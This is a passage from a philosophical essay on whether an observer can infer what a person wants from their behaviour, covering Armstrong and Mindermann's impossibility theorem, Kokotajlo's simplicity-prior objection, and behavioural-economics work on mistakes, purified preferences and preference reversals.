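Her friends may object that the rule should not have counted her choices at the party, where a host was holding out a plate, or at home, where she was tired. Perhaps charity should require only that people do what they want when they are calm and nobody is pressing them, which is true only of the morning at the bakery. If we still assume that her wants are steady, a single reward function again remains, and it ranks leaving the cake above eating it in all three situations. On this reading, she wants to be healthy and gives in at the party and at home.

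Both rules are charitable, and neither is eccentric. An economist might well favour the first and a doctor the second. Each narrows eight reward functions to one, which is more than Davidson asked for. But the two reward functions they select are exact negatives of each other, so no change of units turns one into the other. Lewis would say that at least one of the rules is wrong about what it is to want something, and that a fuller list of constraints would show which. Armstrong would say that someone has to choose the rule, because the woman's behaviour is the same under both.

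## The view that simplicity can find the split

If a simplicity prior selected the intended pair, nobody would have to choose between the economist's rule and the doctor's. An observer would take the compatible pair with the shortest program and read off what the woman on the diet wants. Armstrong thinks this fails even in principle. In 2019 Kokotajlo replied that the arguments for its failure are weak and, if they worked, would also show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics. Their disagreement depends on how many more bits it takes to describe the woman's wants and failings once someone has the shortest possible description of what she does, and nobody has measured this.

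### What the proofs establish

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), an earlier version of the paper that contains Theorem 1, gives the three degenerate pairs as code. The code for each pair is the shortest program that outputs the woman's policy, plus a few lines. Her policy may take billions of bits to describe, but the extra lines are as short as they would be for a thermostat.

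The published paper makes "a few lines" precise with a condition on the programming language. A language is *c-reasonable*, for some number c, if certain basic conversions take at most c bits each. These include turning a policy into a degenerate pair, applying a planner to a reward function to get the policy back, and putting a minus sign on both halves of a pair. The language rigged to write the intended pair as 0 is not c-reasonable for any small c, because inserting two minus signs in it takes pages of code.

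Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x in such a language. Proposition 7 states that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair cheaply, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c.

Anyone who has a compatible pair, including the intended one, can compute the policy from it cheaply, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

A degenerate pair is therefore at most 2c bits longer than any compatible pair. Proposition 8 is about a pair and its negative. Negating a pair adds at most c bits to its length, and negating it again restores the original, so K(p, R) and K(−p, −R) differ by at most c.

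Under a simplicity prior, however, pairs of similar length can have very different probabilities. If c were 50, the intended pair could still be 100 bits shorter than every degenerate pair, and so about 10^30 times as probable as each. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission asked for upper bounds on the constant, noting that it has to cover several conversions at once and could be large. Without such a bound, the two propositions don't rule out that a simplicity prior strongly favours the intended pair.

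### Charging for time as well as length

The greedy pair is short but slow. To find the highest-scoring action, the planner has to score every available action, and each score requires running the whole policy program to see whether the action matches. With fifty actions, it runs the policy fifty times. A prior that also penalised running time might therefore give the pair a lower probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One, which derives from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. The other adds the running time itself. Having fifty runs instead of one adds fewer than six bits under Levin's measure, but could add more than the length of the whole program under the other.

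Proposition 10 extends the result to both measures. The indifferent pair needs no change, since it runs the policy once. For the greedy pair, the authors let the planner read the source code of the reward function. If the code has the form "1 for whatever this policy program does, 0 for anything else", the planner skips the scoring, runs the policy program once and returns its action. On any other reward function, it behaves greedily. This planner always gives the same answers as the original greedy planner, and on this reward function it is almost as fast as the policy program.

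Penalising the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help either, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward function can be and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two halves to be comparably complex would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs. But an observer could still use the indifferent construction for the woman's mornings and the greedy one for her evenings, adjusting the boundary between them until the halves were comparably complex. The authors see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler than this patchwork.

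### The conjecture

To show that simplicity leads an observer away from the intended pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that the intended pair is much more complex than the simplest compatible pairs. The published paper states this as Conjecture 9 and supports it informally. A reasonable account of a person has a lot of structure that the degenerate pairs lack, such as the strength of each bias. Such an account also contains information that the policy doesn't, and philosophers and economists have tried for years to write one down without success.

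The 2017 version presented the claim as a theorem, but with an assumption that did most of the work. For any compatible pair, it defines a function that compares what the person does in each situation s with the best-scoring action available there:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max_a R(s, a).

Armstrong later called this the *bias function*. It is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and −1 everywhere for the double negative. For the intended pair, it presumably varies a lot. It might be 0 when the woman leaves the cake at the bakery, slightly negative when a host urges her to take a slice, and more negative when she is alone and tired.

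The theorem assumes that describing the policy and this function together takes at least 5c bits more than describing the policy alone. Both can be computed from the intended pair, so the pair's description can be at most c bits shorter than their joint description. The intended pair is therefore more than 4c bits longer than the policy, and longer than any of the three degenerate pairs. The reviewer who asked about the constant called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the number five looked contrived to make the proof work. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

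The bias function B records more than mistakes. When someone with a perfect plan takes a dull train journey to reach a good dinner, B records a shortfall because the journey itself scores badly. B can therefore be intricate even for a flawless planner, though this doesn't settle whether the pair needs a long description.

### Kokotajlo's parallel with physics

Kokotajlo accepts that degenerate pairs are easy to build and nearly as simple as any pair can be. He objects to the rest of the argument by running it on a different subject. Let E be the complete sequence of events in the world. Physicists describe it with *initial conditions* I, the state from which the laws compute the rest of history, and laws L, so that L(I) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it has degenerate pairs too:

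| | One half is empty | The other half is idle |
|---|---|---|
| A person | She wants nothing, and the planner returns her policy anyway | She wants to do exactly what she does, and the planner takes the highest-scoring action |
| The world | The initial conditions are a void, and the law lists every event | The initial conditions contain every event, and the law does nothing |

The degenerate pairs for the world also use the shortest description of events, so they are nearly as simple as the simplest pair of laws and conditions. The reasons for Conjecture 9 also apply. The true laws and conditions are complicated, they settle matters that the list of events leaves open, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. If these reasons showed that simplicity fails to pick out the intended account of a person, they would also show that it fails to pick out the true laws.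 Most philosophers of science would reject that conclusion, or at least would not accept it on these grounds. Kokotajlo infers that the argument proves too much.

Picking a degenerate pair would matter in physics too. Suppose someone asks whether any missiles would have been launched if the nuclear launch codes had appeared on the internet. To answer, one changes the conditions and applies the same laws. If the law is only a list of what actually happened, it gives the same list under any conditions, so posting the codes looks harmless. Armstrong thinks the division is much more natural in physics than in people, but Kokotajlo's objection depends only on both arguments missing the same step, not on the two divisions being equally natural.

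He finds that step by taking the reasons for Conjecture 9 one at a time. The first is that the intended pair may be very complicated. He replies that a human policy is complicated too, and that the pair should be compared with the simplest way of generating that policy. The second is that the pair may contain more information than the policy, but he points out that the same is true of every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. The third is that people have failed to find the pair, to which he answers that nobody in physics or psychology has searched by going through programs in order of length.

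These replies and Proposition 7 are compatible with what he calls the *Occam sufficiency hypothesis*, the claim that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the woman's policy works by applying the intended planner to the intended reward function. Every degenerate pair then contains a copy of the intended pair, plus a little extra code that hides it.

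*Occam's Razor*, an introduction to the formal version of the principle, has an example that shows how this would work. Someone explains the sequence 0101010101 to a friend by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The message still has to include the sequence, because "a witch did it" doesn't specify which digits came out. The sender could shorten the sequence to "01, five times", but the witch would still be extra. A planner that just returns the woman's policy is like the witch, because it adds a few bits to the best explanation. If the best explanation is the intended pair, that pair wins by only those few bits.

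### What Kokotajlo believes

Kokotajlo doubts the hypothesis, though he defends it against a bad argument. One of his reasons is a bizarre rival to the intended pair. He imagines a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants run enormous simulations, including one of our universe, and then write out Kokotajlo's own policy in flaming letters. A program that runs this universe until the letters appear and then reads them might be very short, and nothing in it would correspond to his wants. He thought that a prior that penalised running time might exclude this program. Levin's measure would penalise it only weakly, since it adds just 100 bits for a program that runs 2^100 times as long as its rival. When Armstrong pointed him to the result on running time, Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair might still be the simplest once time counts. That result does not rule this out.

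He also expects better theories of the brain to describe behaviour with many components instead of two. People would then have to argue about which components a helper should serve and which it should try to improve on, and he suspects that some of those arguments would depend on philosophical questions about rationality. If so, an observer could find the simplest program and still not know which part of it to call the reward function.

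Still, Kokotajlo thinks people do use something like Occam's razor on each other. His example is a donor who gives little to charity, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective causes. On one account, the donor wants to help the poor, and a series of special excuses explains why he does it so badly. On the other, he wants his friends and himself to believe that he wants to help the poor. Both accounts fit his behaviour equally well, but the second needs no excuses. Someone who still thinks the first is right has found a case in which simplicity gives the wrong answer. Kokotajlo leans towards thinking that the man doesn't care about the poor, and that the simplicity of the second account shows this.

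This is a good description of how people judge donors, but it gives limited support to the hypothesis. Whoever offers these two accounts already assumes that the man has ordinary human wants and pursues them more or less sensibly. The example leaves out the account on which he wants to make exactly the donations he makes, each for its own sake, and the one on which he wants nothing at all. So it shows that simplicity can help to choose between reasonable candidates. Armstrong could accept that, since his complaint is that simplicity doesn't rule out the unreasonable ones.

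### Do biases cost extra?

In the discussion that followed, Armstrong agreed that his side had much stronger formal support for the claim about degenerate pairs than for the claim about the intended pair. He defended the second claim by pointing to the bias function. The intended pair specifies, for example, that *anchoring* (an irrelevant number pulling people's estimates towards it) is a bias, but that paying more for better-tasting chocolate is not. None of the degenerate pairs contains anything so specific, so he argued that the intended pair must contain this information in addition to the policy.

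He compared the two cases to computer files compressed as far as possible. One file unpacks into a picture, which stands for the policy, and perhaps a small blank picture. The other unpacks into the same policy picture plus a large, detailed one, which stands for the bias function. As long as the detailed picture is at least partly independent of the policy picture, the second file has to be larger.

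Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question, because if the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy, the file that contains both pictures is about the same size as the file that contains one. Armstrong conceded that a simple rule might produce the bias function from the policy, but said that this needs support, and that the fact that nobody has found such a rule is evidence against it.

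Kokotajlo is right about the logic. However detailed the second picture is, it need not make the file noticeably larger. If it is the photographic negative of the first, for instance, the file needs only the first picture and an instruction to reverse the tones. What matters is therefore how much of the bias function remains to be specified after the policy, not how complex the function is. Armstrong's comparison includes a condition of independence, but he gives little reason to think it holds.

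His appeal to the failed search is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody has anything close to the shortest program for a person's policy, so nobody has yet been able to check whether a simple rule extracts the biases from it. Nobody can settle the matter by calculating complexities either, because no program can calculate the complexity of every string. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose such a program existed. A short program could then use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But that short program would be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Someone who happened to find a short rule that recovers the intended pair could show that the pair has low complexity, but there is no general method for showing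 that no such rule exists.

Armstrong's short restatement, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, claims that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. A commenter doubted this, because behaviour is full of detail that has nothing to do with what people want. The reply was that "people are always fully rational and always take the action they want" accounts for all of that detail more simply than any account that includes biases.

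Letting the intended pair get some things wrong doesn't save the commenter's point. The pair could ignore the woman's stumbles and sneezes, and a separate list could record them as exceptions. But the pair and the list together still generate the whole policy, so their combined length can't be less than K(π) by more than a small constant. Allowing exceptions shortens the pair itself, but it doesn't increase how much shorter the whole description can be than the degenerate pairs.

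Another commenter doubted the hypothesis because there are so many pairs. If N pairs are about as complex as the intended one, the intended pair seems to have about a one in N chance of being the simplest. In the world of three situations, about 16.8 million pairs are compatible with the woman's policy. Fewer than 1,024 programs are shorter than ten bits, so even an observer who already has the policy can describe fewer than 1,024 of those pairs that briefly. A pair drawn at random has less than one chance in 16,000 of having such a short description.

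Kokotajlo replied that theories can be similar in complexity without being equally complex. Many rivals to a good theory are that theory with a small twist added, which always makes them longer, so a search for the shortest theory would not settle on one of them, however many there were. The commenter found this persuasive for the laws of physics, given unlimited data, but thought it plainly false for people, and would have been astonished to learn that humans have a reward in their heads that drives what they do.

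The count shows that very few pairs can be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo's reply explains how the intended pair could be among them, but the explanation works only if the other pairs are twisted versions of it. If the shortest program for the woman's policy contains nothing like wants and plans, the intended pair is one of the many longer ones, and the commenter's pessimism is reasonable.

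### The size of the gap

To state the dispute exactly, suppose there are finitely many situations, actions and possible scores, so that policies, planners and reward functions are all finite tables. Let π* be a shortest program for the policy π, and let K(p, R | π*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner p and reward function R when given π*. This length measures the extra information needed to specify the split once the policy is known.

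The *chain rule* for Kolmogorov complexity says how much it takes to describe two things together. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* gives the usual form, in which the complexity of x and y together is the complexity of x plus the complexity of y given x, with an error that grows like the logarithm of the total. For a policy of a billion bits, that logarithm is about 30 bits, which is too coarse for comparing pairs that differ by ten. Supplying the shortest program π* instead of π itself reduces the error to a constant, provided that programs mark their own endings. Then

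K(π, p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that may depend on the language but not on the woman. Because p(R) = π, a program that outputs the pair needs only a fixed extra instruction to output the policy too. So K(π, p, R) = K(p, R) + O(1), and

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1).

Every compatible pair has complexity of at least K(π), so the pairs differ only in how much complexity they add to that. Degenerate pairs add only a small constant, by Proposition 7. Conjecture 9 is, in effect, that the intended pair adds a lot. Under the Occam sufficiency hypothesis, it adds almost nothing, because π* already uses the intended pair to produce its behaviour and a short instruction can extract it.

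The hypothesis is plausible for some machines. One example is a chess program that scores positions by counting pieces and looks three moves ahead. A table of its moves in every possible position would be astronomically long, and its bias function would be intricate, since the program gives up pawns to win queens. Yet the shortest way to produce the table may well be to run something like the program, with its scorer and its search. Given that program, specifying the split would take very little extra description.

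Armstrong's *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short procedure that might extract it. The procedure scans an agent's code for one part that assigns numbers to histories and another, the planner, that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it can verify that the agent acts by running the second part on the first, it returns the first as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it returns a trivial reward. No procedure can check every program this way, but a short one works for many programs, even when the planner and reward function it finds are far longer than the procedure itself. If the shortest program for the woman's policy contained these two parts in a form the scanner could find, the extra length needed to specify the intended pair would be at most the length of the scanner, however intricate her biases were.

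Armstrong expects the simple scanner to return the trivial reward when run on a human brain. For people he wants a more complicated scanner, full of assumptions about how humans work, and he sees no reason it must be as complex as the preferences it extracts. This is encouraging for anyone willing to write such assumptions down, but it doesn't help simplicity on its own. The hypothesis holds only if the observer doesn't need even one sentence of psychology. "People who make sandwiches usually want sandwiches" has 44 letters, and well-compressed English takes roughly one bit per letter. If the observer needed that sentence to get from π* to the intended pair, and nothing shorter would do, the prior would put the intended pair at a disadvantage of about 18 trillion to one.

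### Ten bits and a change of language

Suppose the hypothesis is true, the intended pair is the shortest, and its negative is ten bits longer. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of the intended pair. These odds come entirely from the programming language, and no observation will ever change them.

A second language can reverse them. It works like the first, except that every program begins with a marker. If the marker is a single 0, the computer runs the rest of the program in the first language and returns the negative of the resulting pair. If the marker is twelve 1s, it returns the pair unchanged. When the intended pair takes n bits in the first language, its negative takes n + 1 in the second, because the program is a 0 followed by the old program for the intended pair. The intended pair takes n + 12 bits if it is written directly, or n + 11 if a 0 is put before the old program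 for its negative.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Length of (p, R) | n | n + 11 |
| Length of (−p, −R) | n + 10 | n + 1 |
| Prior odds, (p, R) to (−p, −R) | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |

The second language is rigged, but only by twelve bits, which is less than two typed characters take up in most computer files. The language that writes the intended pair as 0 needs an entire account of a person built into it, whereas this one needs only a preference for minus signs and is still c-reasonable for a modest c. The same kind of change can favour a degenerate pair. For example, a language in which a single 0 means "keep the policy and replace the reward with zero" could put the indifferent pair ahead of an intended pair that had led by ten bits.

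A large gap in length between two pairs is more likely to survive a change of language. If translating between two languages adds at most d bits, each pair's length changes by at most d, and the gap between two pairs changes by at most 2d. A gap of a million bits would therefore survive a switch between any two ordinary programming languages, while a gap of ten bits might not. But Proposition 7 limits how much shorter the intended pair can be than the degenerate ones, and Proposition 8 limits how much shorter it can be than its own negative. Both limits are small multiples of c. So in any language with a small c, simplicity can favour the intended pair only by a small margin, although it could count against that pair by a very large one.

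Kokotajlo thought that the point about negatives, if correct, would make Occam's razor useless everywhere, because one can add two cancelling reversals to any theory. Armstrong answered that the razor evidently works in other fields, so this one must be different. They may both be partly right. Physicists call the electron's charge negative and the proton's positive, and they could swap the two labels in all their equations without changing any prediction. Occam's razor gives them no serious reason to prefer one labelling, and they don't need one, because nobody uses the sign without the equations that go with it. But a friend who wants to help the woman takes the reward function out of its pair and acts on it alone. He would act with almost complete confidence using either language's odds, but the second's would lead him to work against what she wants.

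## The view that true preferences lie beneath mistakes, and its denial

Economists who study mistakes assume that people have preferences and sometimes fail to act on them. They look for signs of the failure in the behaviour itself, and rarely search for the shortest program behind it. On this view, the woman on the diet really wants either her health or the cake, and a careful observer could find out which, using a few assumptions that almost nobody would dispute.

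Ordinary life offers plenty of support for the view that true preferences lie beneath mistakes. Someone who eats cake may later lie awake wishing she had left it alone. If we assume she wants everything she does, we have to say that she also wants to lie awake regretting the cake. It is more natural to say that she wanted to be healthy all along and has noticed that she failed.

People also correct themselves. When Savage first met the Allais paradox, he made the usual pair of choices, which violates his own rule. He then noticed that only eleven of the hundred tickets mattered, and asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he changed his second choice and described this as correcting an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, observed the same thing in a laboratory. They gave people an incentive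 to report which principles they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider any choice that broke one of those principles. Many revised their choices to fit the principles. This is better evidence than Slovic and Tversky's, whose participants changed their minds after the experimenters had argued for an answer.

Some people even pay to restrict what they can do later. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines an account that would return their money after six months only if a urine test showed they had stopped smoking. About one in nine accepted, which someone who simply wanted to smoke would have no reason to do. Smokers offered the account were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not.

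Each of these observations fits many compatible pairs, as Theorem 1 guarantees. The economists' case is strong because the observations so often agree. The woman who regrets the cake at midnight is also likely to call it a slip when a friend asks at breakfast, and to ask her husband not to buy another. One lasting want and a tendency to give in when she is tired explain all three. Scientists usually treat such agreement as a sign that they have found a real cause.

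### How a bet can reveal a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, turn this way of thinking into a method. The observer first assumes just enough about a person's preferences to infer her beliefs from her bets. Often it is enough to assume that she prefers more money to less. The observer then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the observer looks for a theory of the mistake that explains as much of her other behaviour as possible, and uses it to work out what she wants where that is less obvious.

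Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row. A bet on tails pays $1 with probability 0.45 if the next flip is tails, and a bet on heads pays $1 with probability 0.55 if it is heads. Betting on heads gives a 27.5 per cent chance of the dollar, and betting on tails gives 22.5 per cent. Someone who bets on tails is therefore accepting a lower chance of winning, unless she thinks tails has a probability above 0.55. If she also bets on heads after a run of tails, and shows no such leaning before seeing any flips, she probably believes the gambler's fallacy, that a side that hasn't come up lately is due.

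The observer can now infer which berry she prefers. After six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. She attaches the blueberries to whichever side she thinks is more likely, so she must prefer them. An observer who assumed that she makes no mistakes would have learned nothing from these choices. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people's choices can reveal their preferences even when those choices fail to satisfy them.

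The method depends on a dollar being worth as much to the bettor when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails. Without that assumption, she might be making no mistake and might just enjoy winning on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin rightly call the assumption "painfully reasonable", but it is still normative, because no bet on the coin could confirm it.

They acknowledge this in a shorter paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), which states that any behaviour, combined with any claim about which circumstances make people better off, is consistent with perfect rationality. They call the theorem behind this mathematically trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann call theirs. The paper's example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death, but who might still be happiest if someone imposed the death on her and left her no choice. Asking her whether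 she wants the option of cake would not settle whether this is true, because that question already gives her a way to avoid dying.

Nobody worries about that case, but milder versions of it are common. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* lists reasons why people care about choosing as well as about what they get, including guilt, pride and the effort of a hard decision. When they do, picking an option themselves differs from having someone else pick it for them. The woman may accept cake at a party because refusing would feel rude, and still wish her host had not baked it.

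The argument also depends more on its assumptions as the examples come closer to her own situation. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who bets that she will exercise tomorrow and then always watches television. If she prefers to attach a small payment to the option she will actually take, the bet shows that she has misjudged her future behaviour, but not that she ought to have exercised. To show that, they add the observation that she would choose in advance to have exercise as her only option.

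We can know that someone has made a mistake without knowing what they want. Suppose a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose now to do so, but asks for one when labour begins. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she couldn't imagine how bad the pain would be, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she has a self-control problem. Kőszegi and Rabin regard this ambiguity as a major problem for their approach. They reply that economists often face two theories that fit the same facts, and should look for further predictions on which the theories differ.

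An experiment they cite shows how hard this can be. Giordano and colleagues (2002) asked heroin addicts how much they would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Addicts who were satiated offered significantly less than addicts who were craving the drug, although both groups were valuing a dose in the same future state. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people underestimate a craving when they don't have it. But the gap would look the same if people with a craving overestimated how much a dose would be worth to them later. The difference in prices suggests that at least one group is wrong, but we need a theory of the mistake to tell which.

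### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge people's welfare without looking for preferences behind their choices. They distinguish the options in front of someone from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the setting that may affect her choice but that a planner choosing for her would ignore. These might include the order of the options on a list or a number mentioned beforehand. Option x ranks above option y if she never chooses y when x is also available. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the rule may leave the two unranked.

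They prove that this ranking is never circular, however erratic the choices are, and that any other ranking that never overrules a choice leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked.

Suppose the woman eats in a cafeteria that sells cake, fruit and a stale roll. Some days a poster of a cake hangs above the counter, and on others a poster of an orchard. She chooses as follows:

| On offer | Under the cake poster | Under the orchard poster |
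|---|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake and roll | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and roll | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Cake | Fruit |

She never takes the roll when she could have something else, so cake and fruit both rank above it, but they remain unranked against each other. The manager learns that he can stop selling rolls, but he still doesn't know which poster to hang.

To get further, he has to disregard some of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when someone misunderstands her options, so a fact about the posters can determine which choices he ignores. If the cake poster falsely says the cake is sugar-free, she thought she was choosing something else, so he can ignore the whole left-hand column, and fruit now ranks above cake. If the lie is on the orchard poster instead, he can ignore the right-hand column, and cake ranks above fruit.

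Now suppose that both posters are truthful. A dietitian says the picture of cake sets off a craving and stops the diner from thinking about her health. The baker who supplies the cafeteria says the picture of the orchard makes the diner feel guilty about a harmless pleasure. The dietitian would delete the left-hand column and the baker would delete the right-hand one, so they would reach opposite rankings of cake and fruit. They disagree about which feelings disqualify a choice, although they agree about everything the diner does and might agree about what she feels.

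Bernheim and Rangel try to limit such quarrels by defining a mistake narrowly, as a choice that a person makes in a suspect setting and that contradicts her choices in sound ones. A setting is suspect if she misunderstands her options there. Their examples include American visitors to Britain who are hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. These visitors are clearly not paying attention, but the woman who eats cake at home at night can see what it is. Calling her choice a mistake would require further evidence that she wasn't processing information properly. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that the sight of things associated with a drug can distort a user's forecast of the reward, but that argument doesn't easily extend to an ordinary slice of cake.

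Their discussion also weakens the evidence from people who pay to bind themselves. Someone may choose one thing a day ahead and another when the moment comes. One could argue that the earlier choice is better because temptation hasn't yet interfered with it, or that the later one is better because only then does she appreciate what is at stake. Asking her which choice should count doesn't settle the matter, because she would have to answer in advance, when the reward is still far off, and the dispute is about whether choices made at such a distance deserve more trust. The same problem applies to the smokers who opened accounts, since their deposits show what they wanted on the day they signed.

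Counting the woman's judgements doesn't resolve this either. She spends far more of her life away from cake than in front of it, so her calm judgements outnumber her tempted ones. But Bernheim and Rangel object that there are many ways to count settings, and that people may choose best in a rare one.

They take no position on whether people have true preferences. Other economists mostly do separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Rees-Jones (2024) writes in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that researchers increasingly build one model of people's welfare and another of the forces that lead people to decide unwisely. Those forces can include preferences that are "judged as normatively irrelevant", so some researchers class part of what people want with their mistakes. It is hard to see how they could identify that part from a record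 of behaviour.

### The agent inside the shell

*Preference purification* is the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term for trying to recover what people would have preferred without their errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that there are often no such preferences to recover.

In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received a mug and said how much they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Few people would say that the way the experimenter presents the mug is a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But that doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

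Infante and colleagues accept that mistakes are easier to identify in some cases. When several companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that picks an expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake, because it wants to pay less. An observer can rank the tariffs by price without asking anyone, but has no such independent ranking when people value a mug or choose between an apple and a Mars bar.

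In their view, economists who purify preferences picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell gives the agent poor information and carries out its decisions badly, and the economist tries to see through it to what the agent wants. They object that nobody has described this agent's psychology. Economists explain why people deviate from rational choice, but they treat rational choice itself as what remains when the causes of deviation are gone. Daniel Kahneman had already pointed out that rational behaviour needs a psychological explanation as much as irrational behaviour does.

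A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective system that many psychologists distinguish from a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later and seems to help when the fast one gets into difficulty, so it need not be able to rank everything by itself.

They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If a true preference lies beneath Joe's choices, SuperReasoner should be able to act on it wherever the cake is. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may not be enough to determine which is better overall. If it isn't, he will still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent,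 as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

If a fully rational person must have a preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to make one up. We might be unable to know which preference he would pick, and Joe never had that preference anyway.

This also changes how we should interpret people's corrections of their own choices. Savage found two of his choices inconsistent and used a third to decide between them. That was sensible, but he could have restored consistency by changing the first choice instead of the second. His satisfaction with the result shows only that he found it acceptable, and he may not have preferred it from the beginning. The revisions that Nielsen and Rehbeck observed are open to the same doubt, because we can't tell from a principle of consistency alone which of two clashing choices is wrong.

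Some economists use formulas to correct people's choices. Suppose a doctor has to treat an unconscious patient and knows how he answered a survey about risky treatments. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed fitting a model to such answers in which people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little, then replacing those weights with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made an error. The survey told him the probabilities, and he would have repeated them correctly if asked. The model shows that he chose *as if* he had false beliefs, but he may not have had any.

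Hausman replied in the same journal. He separated their criticism into three claims: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He questioned all three and distinguished his own view from that of the behavioural economists. For Hausman, a preference is a person's overall judgement of which option is better. It is usually good evidence of what would benefit her, but satisfying it is not what makes her life go well. He can therefore regard purification as a way of improving that evidence, as a doctor might discount a reading from a faulty thermometer.

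Infante and colleagues replied to Hausman in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). They accepted that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised, but maintained that his defence of it still relies on an inner rational agent.

Each side has a point about a different kind of correction. If the woman eats a slice without knowing that it contains nuts, we can say she would have refused it had she known, without assuming an inner rational agent. She has a firm wish to avoid nuts, and we are only supplying a missing fact. But when economists want a complete ranking of everything she might choose, the same in every setting, supplying facts may not produce one. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a way to defend purification without the inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns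 whether their attitudes fit together, and bases purification on the second. This removes the need for a flawless reasoner inside Joe, but it doesn't guarantee a unique result, because there may be several ways to make his attitudes fit together.

### Preferences made during the choice

If Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, he must form one while choosing. Psychologists have tested this idea by asking about the same preference in more than one way.

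Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like these:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Lose otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone who prefers the safe bet ought to ask more for it. But in the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that pricing a bet draws attention to the size of the prizes, whereas choosing between bets draws it to the chance of winning.

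The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to show that the effect would disappear under conditions economists would accept, including real money, but it persisted.

Believers in true preferences can answer that people choose correctly and price badly. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding a fixed sum of money to the comparison. If someone prices the long shot at $5 but would rather have $4 in cash than play it, her price is too high by the standard of her own choices. They found that this kind of overpricing accounted for most of the reversals. The result helps locate the inconsistency, but calling the prices wrong assumes that straightforward choices are the right standard. Someone who trusted prices more could describe the same answers as bad choices.

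The best-known experiments on arbitrary numbers come from "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it. They had a real chance of having to buy. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth. For a bottle of rare wine, the averages were $37.55 and $11.73.

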